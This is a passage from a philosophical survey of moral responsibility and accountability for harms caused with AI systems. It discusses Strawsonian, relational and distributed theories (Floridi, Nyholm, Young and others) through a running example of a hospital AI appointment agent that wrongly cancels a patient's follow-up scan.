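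Timaite and Castelle's practical worry is "agency washing", in which a company persuades the public that its product is an agent and may then be able to push the blame for failures onto the product. They suggest that society should instead license AI agency deliberately, as California has done with self-driving cars, by granting permission within a limited domain and sometimes withdrawing it. They also offer some everyday tests of whether people really treat a model as accountable, such as whether they would give an AI agent a gift and expect one back.

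The warning about blame is sound, but the claim about agency is too strong. In their own analysis, flexibility consists of abilities, and how much of an ability a system has does not depend on what anyone thinks of it. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which they could not do a few years ago, and this improvement is not a change in people's attitudes. The argument fits accountability much better. Being accountable requires others who can demand an account, so a model can become more capable without becoming any more accountable.

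Timaite and Castelle also say that their view does not rest on the concept of responsibility, which they think people often confuse with accountability. If they are right, calling the appointment agent an agent does not excuse the hospital group, but their view does not show how the group, the lab and the clerk should divide the blame.

### Do relational selves share responsibility?

The claim that relations make people what they are does not by itself imply that responsibility for what people do must be shared. That conclusion needs another premise, roughly that *whoever helps to make an agent what it is shares responsibility for what that agent does*.

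People can help to constitute each other without sharing responsibility. Someone is a creditor only because somebody else is a debtor, but they do not share the debt. A doctor is a doctor partly because she has patients, but a patient does not share the blame when she operates carelessly. Lyreskog and colleagues allow that the parties in a network can help to constitute each other. If that were enough for shared responsibility, the patient who missed the scan would be partly responsible for missing it, since a hospital is a hospital only in relation to patients.

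One could narrow the premise to people who knowingly influenced the act. A manager who taught her staff to ignore false duplicates would then share responsibility for the cancelled scan, but any individualist would agree, because of what she did and knew. A more promising option is to narrow the premise to relations that carry duties, such as the hospital group's relation to its patients. But the duty then explains the responsibility, and a person can have duties to others whether or not those others are part of her self.

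Responsibility cannot be shared if the parties merge into a single agent, as a bolder theorist might say they do, because it then belongs to that agent alone. Lyreskog and colleagues mention that P and Q could sometimes be identical.

The same theory of the self can also support opposite verdicts on the same person. Suppose an engineer at the lab noticed during testing that the model was mistaking follow-up scans for duplicates, and she did not report it. She had spent her whole career at the lab, where everyone treated such errors as noise.

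The engineer's history might excuse her. The philosopher Susan Wolf describes JoJo, a sadistic tyrant's son who grows up admiring his father and adopts his values completely. Wolf thinks JoJo is not responsible for his cruelty because his upbringing destroyed his ability to tell right from wrong. If the lab formed the engineer's judgment in the same way, perhaps she could not see that the errors mattered.

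Her role might instead strengthen her obligations. If being a safety engineer is part of who she is, then she is obliged to report errors, and keeping quiet is a failure in that role. Ames and Rosemont's Confucian would expect her to protest, even to the people who trained her.

Which verdict is right depends on whether the lab damaged the engineer's ability to recognise a reason to speak up, or only made it awkward to act on one. Her excuse looks weak because, unlike JoJo, who was a child with no other model to follow, she is an adult who could read about patient safety and knew what the product was for. Being shaped by others cannot be an excuse in itself, since it is true of everyone. Holroyd's *The metaphysics of relational autonomy* connects this debate to the older one about determinism, where blanket excuses raise the same problem.

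### Christman's objection

John Christman accepts that relationships shape people, but in *Relational Autonomy, Liberal Individualism, and the Social Constitution of Selves* (2004) he objects to making them part of the definition of autonomy. If autonomy requires the right kind of social relations, then people who reflectively choose a life of obedience count as non-autonomous by definition. Christman calls this *perfectionism*, meaning that it builds a contested ideal of the good life into a concept that should be neutral. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a soldier's code of honour that demands unconditional obedience. Christman wants to allow that someone could hold such a code autonomously. Critics also worry that calling people non-autonomous invites others to make decisions for them.

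Andrea Westlund replied with a constitutive theory meant to avoid this. On her account, autonomous people are disposed to hold themselves answerable to criticism of the commitments they act on. They can live deferentially, as long as they would respond to a challenge to that way of life. Westlund denies autonomy only to people so deferential that they hear every challenge as addressed to somebody else. An example would be an engineer who answered every question about safety with "you'd have to ask my manager" and sincerely felt that no such question was ever for them.

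In a 2011 symposium, Christman asked why answering critics should make Westlund's account of autonomy relational. He argued that if the point is to test one's reasons, a cleverly programmed machine could ask the questions just as well. That possibility now seems realistic, and Kempt and colleagues argue that machines that prompt people to reflect can support their autonomy, especially when the people around them are oppressive. Westlund replied to Christman that a deferential person may be fully able to assess reasons but lack any sense that she *owes* anyone an answer, and owing is a relation between parties. Benson (2011), in *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy*, supports Westlund's general approach but doubts that it is neutral, since people disagree about when anyone owes an answer, though he does not think this makes it perfectionist.

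Westlund's reply works because her theory rules out very few ways of life. But she also allows the critics to be imaginary, so autonomy ultimately requires only a disposition of the individual, which Kaiserman's Individualism can easily accommodate. Christman's objection applies in full to Oshana's theory, which is harder for Individualism to accommodate because it depends on real social conditions. Even so, much of what Oshana adds is practical power over one's situation, which individualists already count as part of control.

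### What the relational self changes about the cancelled scan

The judgment of the clerk changes little, since Oshana and the individualist would both hesitate to blame someone with so little practical power at work. In the lab case, the theory prompts questions an investigator might otherwise skip, about what the staff learned to ignore and who taught them. The answers could extend blame to managers without removing it from an engineer who knew better.

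The hospital group is still the party most likely to be responsible. A role-based view reaches this conclusion more directly than an individualist one, because the group had taken the patient into its care and it was the group's job to see that she got her scan. The two views differ if the group took every reasonable precaution. The individualist then finds nobody to blame. A Confucian or a follower of Metz could agree about blame and still hold that the group owes the patient an explanation and a prompt new scan. That obligation comes from their relationship and would exist even if the group and the patient were completely separate selves.

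## Responsibility as a practice between those who harm and those who are harmed

The hospital group owes its explanation to the patient who missed the scan. A journalist might want one too, but the patient has a claim to it that a journalist lacks. Some philosophers think all responsibility works like this and exists only within people's practice of making demands on each other.

Relational accounts start from Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, which tried to settle a dispute about determinism. The people Strawson calls optimists thought that blame and punishment would make sense even in a deterministic world, because they regulate behaviour in useful ways. Pessimists replied that nobody really deserves blame unless determinism is false. Strawson thought both sides had forgotten what it is like to be injured by someone else. People demand some goodwill from each other, so you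 resent a man who treads on your hand out of contempt far more than one who does it by accident. Bystanders feel indignation on the victim's behalf, and wrongdoers feel guilt. Strawson calls these responses reactive attitudes.

Two kinds of plea can remove resentment. Pleas like "he didn't know" or "he was pushed" show that the injury did not come from ill will, but others can still resent the person for other things. When the plea is "he's only a child", people drop the demand for goodwill altogether. They take what Strawson calls the *objective attitude*, and see the child as someone to manage or train. If your attitude to a man is wholly objective, "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him". Later writers call these two kinds of plea *excuses* and *exemptions*.

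Tollon (2022) argues in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* that AI systems are exempt, at least for now. A passenger who spills coffee on his neighbour during turbulence has an excuse because the circumstances were abnormal. An AI system is exempt because the system itself is abnormal. In the scan case, the clerk may have an excuse, while the appointment agent has an exemption. The patient might still feel angry at the agent, but the sensible response is to correct, restrict or remove it.

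Individualists have to decide how specifically anyone at the hospital group needed to foresee the harm. For Strawson, it matters more whether letting the agent cancel scans unchecked showed indifference to the patients. If the managers never asked what a wrong cancellation would do to someone, they were indifferent, whatever they could have predicted about this particular booking. Individualists can accept this, since indifference is a fact about the managers.

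### Does being responsible come before holding responsible?

Oimann and Tollon (2025) argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that much of the debate about responsibility gaps is an older disagreement about what explains what.

- On a *response-independent* view, being responsible comes first. It is appropriate to hold people responsible only if they already are, because they had enough control and knowledge, for example. The reactive attitudes are at best a good guide to this.
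- On a *response-dependent* view, holding responsible comes first. The reactive attitudes are what responsibility consists in, and they do not track some further fact.

Many philosophers find the response-dependent view in Strawson, although Oimann and Tollon point out that he never used the phrase "holding responsible".

Oimann and Tollon sort seven authors by whether they put being responsible or holding responsible first, and by whether they think there is a responsibility gap. Sparrow and Heather Roff put being responsible first and think there is a gap. Himmelreich, John Danaher and Steven Kraaijeveld also put it first but are sceptical of the gap. Daniel Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh put holding responsible first and deny the gap. Oimann and Tollon found nobody who puts holding responsible first and thinks there is a gap. This does not surprise them, because someone who sees responsibility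 as a set of adaptable practices will probably see a gap as a practical problem. It would also explain why the two camps rarely engage with each other.

The sorting relies on wording, such as whether an author grounds responsibility in "control" or "autonomy". This method is rough, since someone could think that control matters only because people's practices make it matter.

The main worry about response-dependent views is that they seem to make responsibility depend on majority opinion. If most people started holding young children morally responsible, that would not make the children responsible. The usual reply is that the reaction also has to be *fitting*. If someone mistakes a piece of wood in the water for a snake, their fear is understandable but not fitting. Oimann and Tollon think the evidence that people readily blame robots most threatens response-dependent views, but this challenge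 can be answered in the same way.

But something has to make resentment fitting, and if that is control and knowledge, then people are responsible before anyone holds them responsible. Strawson's essay suggests a better answer. Resentment is about ill will or indifference, so it is a mistake where there was neither, just as fear is a mistake where there is no danger. Control and knowledge then matter because they help show what someone's attitude was.

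### Practices that train people to be responsible

In *Scaffolding agency* (2019), McGeer gives a "constructivist" answer, somewhere between the two views. People become fit to be held responsible partly because others hold them responsible. Strawson had noticed that parents treat a child as slightly more responsible than she is, and that she gradually becomes responsible through this practice. McGeer thinks adults need this treatment too, because recognising moral reasons and acting on them is a skill that depends on feedback.

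Suppose a manager ignores a nurse's warning about the appointment agent, and she gets angry. Her anger stings, but he also learns from it that she expected him to listen. He may realise what he overlooked and pay more attention next time. Or he may reply that she sends forty warnings a week and nobody could read them all, and they may work out a better rule for urgent ones. Either way, the exchange makes somebody more responsive to reasons. It can do this even if the manager could not have been expected to act differently at the time, and McGeer thinks philosophers pay too much attention to that moment.

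*Précis of Building Better Beings* (Vargas, 2015) summarises a similar theory, the *agency cultivation model*, which justifies the whole system of praise and blame on the grounds that it tends to make people more responsive to moral considerations.

An individualist can accept much of this as a causal claim, like the claim that teachers shape their students' abilities. The individualist would disagree if the benefits of blaming someone were also supposed to help determine whether that person is to blame.

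### Explanations owed to the person affected

McGeer and Vargas concentrate on what blame does for the person who receives it. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, starts from the other end, with the person affected, whom he calls the *responsibility patient*. (The term has nothing to do with hospitals, though in the scan case they are the same person.)

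Coeckelbergh assumes that only humans can be responsible, and examines why it is hard to say which ones. Many people contribute to an outcome (the problem of "many hands"), and so do many technologies ("many things"). In the crash of Lion Air flight 610, for example, a faulty sensor may have fed data to the aircraft's software. Investigators have to ask who built and maintained each part, and who was responsible for the connections between parts.

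Time makes this harder. The person who wrote the software may have done so years ago and be impossible to trace, other people collected the data, and the police may end up using a face recognition program made for medicine. Suppose the hospital's booking system has always filed follow-up scans under the same code as the original scan. Whoever chose that code had never heard of AI agents, but the choice helped to cause the cancellation. Without records of who did what and when, nobody could trace the cancellation back to that choice.

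Aristotle includes the instrument among the things a person can be ignorant of. Coeckelbergh applies this to a judge who gives someone a longer sentence because an AI system recommended it, but who cannot explain the recommendation. In a sense she does not know what she is doing, and so fails as an agent. She also fails the prisoner, who can rightly demand a reason. The usual case for explainable AI rests on the agent's need for knowledge, but Coeckelbergh thinks the prisoner's claim to a reason is at least as important.

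The judge, not the machine, therefore owes the explanation. Information about how the system works is useful only insofar as it helps her to answer. She doesn't need to know everything about it, because people who ask for an explanation rarely want the complete causal chain. They want the part that matters to them, and Coeckelbergh recommends asking them which part that is. Where machines decide too fast for anyone to give reasons, as in high-frequency trading, he thinks society should consider whether to allow so much automation.

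This makes it clear who is entitled to an answer, but less clear who has to give it. Coeckelbergh says developers and users owe those affected an answer. In the scan case, the lab could explain the model, the hospital group its policy, and the clerk the backlog. The patient might hear all three explanations without finding anyone who would answer for the cancellation.

### The vulnerability gap

Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, think this is the real problem, and that Matthias looked for the gap in the wrong place. They argue that ordinary people also lack full knowledge and control. Hunger, tiredness and hidden biases affect people's choices without their noticing, and people sometimes invent the reasons they give afterwards. If gaps in knowledge and control were enough to remove responsibility, hardly anyone would be responsible for anything. Vallor and Vierkant therefore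 call the two conditions "red herrings" in explaining what is special about AI.

Some of the psychology they cite is shaky, and they acknowledge that researchers dispute how well studies of subliminal influence replicate. The argument does not need those studies, because doctors often cannot say why they missed a diagnosis and their patients still hold them responsible.

Vallor and Vierkant agree with McGeer and Vargas that people can sensibly hold each other responsible despite these limits, because doing so trains them. But they add that the training works only if both sides are vulnerable. When a clinician gives a diagnosis, the patient's health is at stake, and so are the clinician's reputation, confidence and livelihood. Having something to lose gives the clinician a reason to listen if the patient comes back angry. The patient also has duties, such as hearing the clinician's answer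 with some respect.

The software in an AI system has nothing at stake. Vallor and Vierkant think the bigger problem is that victims often cannot reach the people around the software either.

1. A clinician misdiagnoses a patient, who is permanently disabled as a result. Even in hindsight, she has no idea why she got it wrong. Both of them still know that she is the one who must answer for it, even if it turns out that she was not at fault. The patient's pain at being let down may lead her to check her guesses with a colleague in future.
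2. A patient uploads some lab results, and an AI system makes the same error, with the same consequences. A medical professional checks samples of the system's output from time to time but never meets patients. She works in a team with software engineers and data scientists. It is unclear why she should be the one to answer, rather than whoever built the model, and perhaps nobody on the team thinks they owe this patient anything.

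In the second case, there is no one whom the patient trusted and who is exposed to the patient's response. Vallor and Vierkant call this absence the *vulnerability gap*. To show that it comes from the number of people involved rather than from their ignorance, they change the second case so that a medic invented, built and deployed the system alone. She understands the faulty diagnosis no better than the team did, but she clearly has to answer for it.

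This variation changes two things at once, though. The inventor has a relationship with the patient, but she also decided to build the system and use it on patients, so Himmelreich could say she is responsible because she controlled the risk.

Another of Vallor and Vierkant's examples is a better test because it separates the relationship from control. A stranded passenger confronts an airline desk agent after automated systems have chosen the new flight and lost the bag. The agent can only read out what is on the screen. She is fully exposed to the passenger's anger, but Vallor and Vierkant say the passenger cannot fairly direct it at her, because she did not cause the problem and has no power to fix it. So control still matters to blame even on their account, and the term "red herring" is too strong.

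Being invulnerable does not excuse anyone. An executive whom no victim can reach, and who would feel nothing if one did, can still be to blame for a reckless deployment. Being out of reach is part of what victims resent about such people. If being responsible is more basic than being held responsible, the vulnerability gap is a failure to reach people who may well be responsible. Vallor and Vierkant think the gap is more than that, because they think the reactive attitudes partly constitute responsibility. Their view is close to one that Oimann and Tollon found nobody defending, which is that the practice of holding people responsible is more basic and there is still a gap.

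Like Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Vallor and Vierkant see older versions of the problem in bureaucracies and corporations. They think AI makes it worse by breaking up acts that used to belong to one person. Someone who types a prompt into an image generator and picks a result knows what she is submitting and controls what happens to it. But an artist who would be ashamed to be caught stealing from a colleague feels much less shame when the tool did the copying. Their evidence is thin, since it comes from how people talk in online arguments, but the hospital version is easy to imagine. A clerk who cancelled an urgent scan by hand would probably feel guilty, while one who told an agent to clear a backlog might never learn that it had cancelled the scan.

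### Blame that works and blame that people deserve

If blame is meant to produce better people, it might seem right to blame an innocent person whenever this would do enough good, or to spare a guilty one whom blame would not improve. Strawson made a similar complaint about the optimists. He agreed that blame has useful effects, but thought an account based on social utility alone leaves out "something vital", because people who blame are expressing their attitudes, not just applying a technique. *Beyond the Moral Influence Theory?* argues that Vargas's model keeps all the defects of older theories that treat blame as a way to influence behaviour. McGeer (2014) sees less conflict here and reads Strawson himself as a consequentialist.

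Vargas can reply that the effects justify the system of blame, not each act of blame within it. If a system blamed innocent people whenever it was useful, people would soon learn that blame has little to do with what they did, and blame would stop training them. A good system would therefore blame only people who did wrong without an excuse, which brings back the control and epistemic conditions as rules.

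This handles the case of the innocent person, but it works less well for a hardened wrongdoer, who seems blameworthy even if blaming them would benefit nobody. The effects of blame are a good reason to keep the practice, but they don't reliably show who deserves blame.

In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin 2024), Dane Leigh Gogoshin doubts that the effects are good, arguing that blame often teaches people to avoid blame. Drivers, for example, may keep to the speed limit to avoid a fine, not because they care about pedestrians. She takes two other examples from the philosopher Bruce Waller. Toyota used to fire assembly workers for mistakes, so workers hid small defects until they became large ones. Quality rose after the company stopped blaming workers and began treating reports of problems as useful. Air traffic control also cut its error rate after a similar change.

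Waller rejects moral responsibility altogether and chose both examples to support his case. Besides changing its attitude to blame, Toyota started looking for deeper causes and listening to its workers. Still, the examples are a problem for McGeer, whose defence of blame depends on what blame achieves. A clerk who expects trouble over false duplicates has a good reason not to report them. This is an argument against blaming staff who report errors, but not much of one against blaming a manager who received the reports and ignored them.

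### Gogoshin's behavioural view

*Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin 2021), an earlier paper, draws a more surprising conclusion from the same doubts, that a robot which reliably followed society's moral rules would be morally responsible and a member of the moral community. Suppose a man breaks a promise to help a friend move house because he wants to watch the end of a match in a sports bar. His friend resents it, but all the resentment does directly is make breaking promises unpleasant. It isn't what made breaking this one wrong, and the man may learn to keep his promises without ever caring about his friend's trust. If responsibility practices can only detect and train behaviour, then the robot would meet the same standard as most people.

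Vallor and Vierkant reply that holding people responsible aims to develop agents who understand moral reasons, not just agents who behave well. They borrow the example of an asteroid, which does not become responsible just because people can steer it away from Earth. The comparison is a little unfair, since an asteroid does not follow rules.

A better reply is that the friend's resentment reaches the man who broke the promise, and he changes or fails to change. The patient's anger does not change the appointment agent unless somebody at the lab or the hospital group decides to retrain or restrict it, so the patient has to address those people. Gogoshin's view would be more plausible for a system that adjusted its own conduct when the people it had harmed complained. In her 2024 paper, she does not rely on the earlier conclusion and assumes that AI systems cannot be responsible in the sense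 of deserving blame.

### Must accountability improve anyone?

One way to avoid these difficulties is to separate accountability from blame, as William Fleisher and colleagues proposed in 2025. They treat accountability as a set of rules about which role holder faces which consequences, so a chief executive might have to apologise and resign over a harm that was not her fault. The rules are worthwhile because they make role holders more careful.

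Vierkant (2026) asks in *Does Accountability Require Agency?* why the person held to account needs any connection to the harm if accountability is justified only by its good effects. Fleisher and colleagues say that holding an unrelated citizen on another continent to account would make little sense, and that punishing a whole group would be unfair. But team fouls in basketball penalise players who have fouled nobody, and most people see nothing wrong with that. When a company pays compensation, its cleaners may miss a pay rise. If only good effects matter, it is hard to see what is wrong with such penalties when they work.

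Vierkant suspects that people find it fairer to sanction someone who was involved because that person can learn from it, which is McGeer's idea again. Fleisher and colleagues could add this requirement, which would make accountability less distinct from responsibility, or leave it out and accept that uninvolved people may sometimes be sanctioned. Vierkant thinks both options are legitimate.

The executive, unlike the cleaner, accepted a well-paid job that gave her power over what the company deploys, and she knew she would have to answer for failures. This is another reason to treat the two differently, whether or not either of them will improve, and it is a good reason to make the executive resign. But her resignation may do little for the person who was harmed, who might prefer to talk to somebody who can still change things.

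### Who has to face the patient

The patient who missed the scan will probably deal with the clerk first. If the clerk, like the airline desk agent, has no say over what the appointment agent may cancel, the patient's anger at the clerk would be understandable but misplaced. The engineers at the lab have no relationship with the patient, and it would be odd to expect each of them to apologise to everyone their model affects. But they owe the hospital group enough information to explain what happened.

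Because the hospital group accepted the patient's trust, someone there with the authority to change what the agent is allowed to do has to answer to the patient. That person should explain the cancellation and listen to how it affected the patient, even if nobody was at fault. Whether the patient should also resent the managers depends on whether they cared enough to take reasonable precautions. If they did, resentment is no longer appropriate once the patient knows this.

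However, if the managers set up the complaints process so that a harmed patient can reach only a powerless clerk or an automated form, they have done the patient a further wrong, whether or not the cancellation was their fault. An individualist should agree, because the managers knew how complaints would be handled and could have arranged it differently.

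## Responsibility spread across networks and social structures

Resentment makes sense towards a manager who was indifferent to patients, but some harms result from the combined effect of many careful decisions. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* (Svetlova, 2022) quotes a warning from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors threats to the financial system. When traders stop understanding what their AI systems are doing, each firm may sensibly switch its own system off. If many firms do this at once and each waits for the others to switch back on first, the whole market can come under stress. A crash could then cost a farmer his income even if he had never bought a share. Svetlova reports that philosophers' verdicts on such cases range from "no one is at fault" to "everyone is responsible".

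### Floridi's faultless responsibility

Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, argues that everyone involved in a *distributed moral action* is responsible for it. Such actions are good or bad results of interactions that are each morally neutral. He thinks ethics usually overlooks them because it starts from intentions. Alice and Bob, each pursuing a different aim, can together cause a disaster that neither intended, and someone who evaluates only intended actions will then find nothing to evaluate. Floridi prefers to start from whoever or whatever the outcome affected, and to ask whether they are better or worse off.

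His procedure has five steps:

1. Identify the outcome.
2. Identify the network of agents whose interactions caused it.
3. Treat every agent in the network as equally and maximally responsible, whatever each of them knew or intended.
4. Correct the outcome, using laws, codes of conduct, incentives and social pressure to change how the agents behave.
5. Repeat until the outcome is acceptable.

An agent here can be a person, a program, or a group of people working through a software platform. It only needs some control over its actions and the ability to interact with others and learn from doing so.

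Step 3 assigns full responsibility to each agent that caused the harm, so four agents would not bear a quarter each. Floridi takes the idea from strict liability, the legal rule that makes people pay for some kinds of damage, such as damage by animals they keep, even if they were careful. An agent can avoid responsibility by showing that it had no part in the interactions. Floridi also wants everyone to know the rule in advance, and to know that everyone else knows it, because people may then restrain each other before any harm occurs.

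He illustrates this with two Dutch court cases. Dutch law lets two cyclists ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled that when a third cyclist joins a pair, all three are entirely responsible, since any of them can easily fix the problem. Boats on the river Merwede were allowed to moor up to three abreast. When a fourth tied up alongside in 1931, the court held only the fourth responsible, because the other three would have found it much harder to fix the problem.

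An individualist could accept both rulings, because both depend on what each party could have done. Floridi differs mainly in presuming that everyone in the network is responsible and then looking for reasons to excuse some of them, whereas an individualist holds an agent responsible only once someone has shown that the agent had control and knowledge. Floridi's theory fits Kaiserman's Individualism, since being one of the causes of an outcome is a fact about an agent and its link to that outcome. Floridi drops the control and epistemic conditions from step 3, but he does not make anyone's responsibility depend on their relations to other people.

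Floridi compares step 3 to *back propagation*, the method engineers use to train neural networks. The training program measures the error in the network's output and works backwards to correct the connections that produced it. It replaces each connection's weight *w* with *w* − *η* ∂*E*/∂*w*, where *E* is the error, ∂*E*/∂*w* is the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes, and *η* sets the size of the correction. A weight that makes no difference to the error stays the same, so the comparison supports unequal responsibility better than it supports holding every agent maximally responsible. Floridi later allows for unequal shares, suggesting that they could be proportional to an agent's ability to avoid the outcome. For instance, two of his cyclists might be less able to avoid it because they are chained together and on their way to a locksmith when the third joins them.

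It still seems unfair to hold people responsible for what they neither intended nor foresaw. Floridi replies that some cases are tragic and unfair, and that in the others people had notice of the rule. But notice helps only those who can act on it, and he concedes that a successful executive can challenge a boss or resign, while a young employee often cannot. He also says the scheme is meant to prevent harm, not to blame anyone, although elsewhere in the paper he calls the agents "blameable". The scheme is easier to defend as a form of accountability than as a theory of who deserves blame.

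Holding each contributor fully responsible can also make people too cautious. If anyone who used a common pasture even once were fully responsible for ruining it, nobody would use it. A hospital might likewise stop using an AI appointment agent that makes fewer mistakes than its clerks. Floridi suggests incentives for taking reasonable risks, similar to the insurance that businesses buy.

### Hanson's extended agency

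The anthropologist F. Allan Hanson includes machines among the things that share responsibility. In *Beyond the Skin Bag*, Hanson (2009) discusses Eurotransplant, a computerised system that uses compatibility, age, waiting time, distance and the balance between member countries to rank patients waiting for donated organs. Hanson asks whether only the people who program and use the system are responsible for its rankings.

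Hanson's answer depends on a theory of action. If people and things can do something only together, the agent is an *extended agency* made up of all of them. When a student finds a book in an online catalogue, the agent is the student together with the database and the software. Likewise, a man with a gun is a different agent from the same man without one. Hanson assumes that whatever performs an act is responsible for it, and concludes that the extended agency as a whole has *joint responsibility*, though he does not claim that the computer is responsible in its own right.

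Hanson responds to the objection that nobody punishes a computer by arguing that something need not be punishable to be responsible, because courts often decide a defendant's guilt before they consider a sentence. He adds that many penalties break up a harmful combination of a person and an object, as when a court suspends a reckless driver's licence or a parent takes a toy away from a child who is being destructive with it.

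Hanson, in *The anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency*, defends the same conclusion by treating moral responsibility as a kind of causal responsibility. Giere, in *Human moral responsibility is moral responsibility enough*, replies that even on a consequentialist view, an object can be causally necessary for an outcome without being morally responsible for it.

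Giere is right about this. A court that suspends a licence separates the driver from the car, but only the driver can contest the decision or learn from it. Hanson's examples are more useful as advice on remedies. After the cancelled scan, the hospital group could retrain the clerk or replace the agent, but it might do better to stop the agent from cancelling scans on a clerk's general instruction. That would break up the harmful combination without settling who should answer for the harm. *A metaphysical account of agency for technology governance* makes the related objection that attributing agency only to combinations of people and technology is of little use to a legal system that has to hold individuals liable.

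### Nyholm's human-led collaborations

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, also thinks that people and machines act together, but he puts the people in charge. He distinguishes several grades of agency, each more demanding than the one before:

- *Basic agency* is pursuing a goal in a way that responds to the surroundings, like a robot that searches a room for objects of a certain shape and drops them in a bucket.
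- *Principled agency* is doing this within rules.
- *Supervised and deferential agency* is doing it under an authority that can step in and stop the agent.
- *Responsible agency* includes understanding criticism of one's conduct, and being able to defend that conduct or change it.

Nyholm thinks a self-driving car has supervised and deferential agency but not responsible agency, partly because it cannot discuss its reasons. Today's AI agents can discuss theirs, but defending an act is not the same as taking responsibility for it.

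Responsibility also depends on who sets the goal. A child who rakes leaves because a parent told her to, with the parent watching, is collaborating with the parent even if she does most of the work. If an adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative, the adult is responsible, even if the child holds the gun. Nyholm thinks that cars and military robots are in the child's position, since people choose their goals and supervise them. Unpredictability alone does not excuse those people, because someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device controlled by a randomising algorithm is responsible for what it does. Köhler denies that AI systems can be partners in a joint action, but Nyholm's conclusion could still hold without the partnership, because the humans are responsible for having started and supervised the work.

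Often the harder problem is deciding *which* human is most responsible. In 2016 one of Google's self-driving test cars hit a bus, and Google accepted some responsibility. A few months later a man died when his Tesla, in autopilot mode, hit a truck that its sensors had missed. Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm thinks it makes sense to hold the customer responsible when a person is supervising the car and would take over if necessary. When the maker monitors the car and keeps updating it to drive as the maker thinks it should, he attributes responsibility to the engineers. If a private owner rides in such a car, the owner chooses the destination and the company determines how the car gets there. Nyholm leaves open which of them is more responsible.

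He does suggest asking who supervises the system, who can start it, stop it or take over, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who understands roughly how it works. Ownership and people's roles matter as well.

The question about preferences is especially useful for AI agents, which have to decide how much risk to take. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, distinguish *proxy agents*, which copy their users' attitudes to risk, from *off-the-shelf tools*, whose developers set or tightly limit those attitudes. Suppose the appointment agent cancels any booking that is probably a duplicate, however harmful a wrong cancellation would be. The hospital group bears more responsibility if it chose that policy, but the lab bears more if it built the policy in and the group could not change it.

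Nyholm accepts that there could be a real responsibility gap if people lost control of a robot altogether. But people can keep a supervisory role in name only. For example, a clerk who starts an agent on a thousand bookings and goes back to answering the phone has set the goal but is hardly supervising the work.

### Young's social connection model

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young was concerned with injustices that persist for years, not with single accidents. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) argues that obligations of justice come from the social processes that connect people, such as the trade that links a shopper to a garment worker in another country. She rejects the assumption that people have these obligations only to those who live under the same constitution.

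Sweatshops are her main example of *structural injustice*. It exists when social processes put large groups of people under systematic threat of domination or deprivation, while giving others a wide range of opportunities. Nobody has to intend this, and most of those involved may be following accepted rules.

Young contrasts two models of responsibility. On the *liability model*, the parties whose actions caused a particular harm are responsible for it. In a sweatshop case, almost everyone has an excuse. The shopper did not know about the conditions, the supervisor was following orders, and the factory owner would otherwise lose the contract to a cheaper rival. On the *social connection model*, everyone who takes part in the processes that produce the injustice shares responsibility for changing them. This responsibility is about the future more than the past. It includes questioning the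 accepted rules, and people can meet it only by acting together.

People do not all have to do the same things, or equally much. In her book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Young gives four parameters for working out what someone should do:

- *Power* is a person's or organisation's influence over the process. A large clothing brand can change factory conditions more than a shopper can.
- *Privilege* is how much someone benefits from the process. People who do well out of it can usually afford to change their habits.
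- *Interest* is how much someone stands to gain from ending the injustice. Its victims have the most to gain, so they share the responsibility too.
- *Collective ability* is access to groups that are already organised, such as unions, churches or student associations.

Young's model is more relational than Floridi's because what people should do depends on their position relative to others. But it is compatible with Kaiserman's Individualism, which is about how responsible someone is for an outcome that has already happened. An individualist could agree with Young about what people should do in the future and still assess each contributor separately after a harm.

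### Buddeberg's shared responsibility for AI

*Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) combines Young's model with the work of the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel. Buddeberg counts answerability to the people affected as part of being responsible. Apel thought everyone capable of joining in an argument shares a further responsibility for discovering problems, getting them discussed, and making sure somebody is assigned to solve them. This *co-responsibility* comes before any particular job. For example, before a hospital can put someone in charge of checking its AI agents, somebody has to notice that the agents need checking.

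Apel's theory is very abstract, and Buddeberg uses Young to say which problems people should look for. She takes her evidence from James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant's *Feeding the Machine* (2024), a study of the people whose labour goes into AI products. It describes workers in East Africa and South-East Asia who prepare training data on very short contracts, for long hours and for pay at or below subsistence level. Buddeberg sees a close parallel with the sweatshops Young discusses, but notes that few users of AI know this labour exists and that AI is now much harder to avoid than cheap clothes. Like Young, she expects change to come from workers who organise, with support from the public and stricter laws.

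Buddeberg relies heavily on public debate, which is a problem because she also thinks the companies behind AI increasingly control that debate through the platforms they own. She accepts that reform may fail but argues that a duty to oppose injustice does not depend mainly on the chance of success. That may be true, but someone deciding where to direct limited effort still needs to know what is likely to work.

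### What happens when everyone is responsible

If thousands of people share responsibility for a harm, each may decide that their part is too small to matter. Floridi himself warns that "distributed" responsibility often becomes "diffused", so that nobody takes it on. He proposes making each agent fully responsible, and expects that the more people are responsible, the more likely one of them is to urge caution. This is less plausible for a thousand engineers, who may each assume that somebody else has raised the problem, than for three cyclists who can see each other.

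Holding everyone fully responsible also goes too far. It would make the person who once chose the booking system's codes as responsible for the cancelled scan as the people who deployed the agent. Unequal shares are a better answer, and Naoe and Young both support them. If a share depends on what a party could have done, it does not shrink as more parties join the network. The hospital group could have required a person to confirm cancellations, and its reason to do so was equally strong whether three or three hundred parties contributed to the agent.

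Shared responsibility can also be too vague to act on. People who are told to help reform the AI industry still don't know what specifically to do. Nyholm's questions help with a single system because they identify the people who can stop or change it. Young's parameters are less decisive because they often point to different people. The workers who prepare training data have a strong interest in better conditions but little power, while an AI company has the power and may profit from leaving things as they are. Young can say that the workers should organise and the company should pay them more, but the parameters do not determine how much effort or money either owes.

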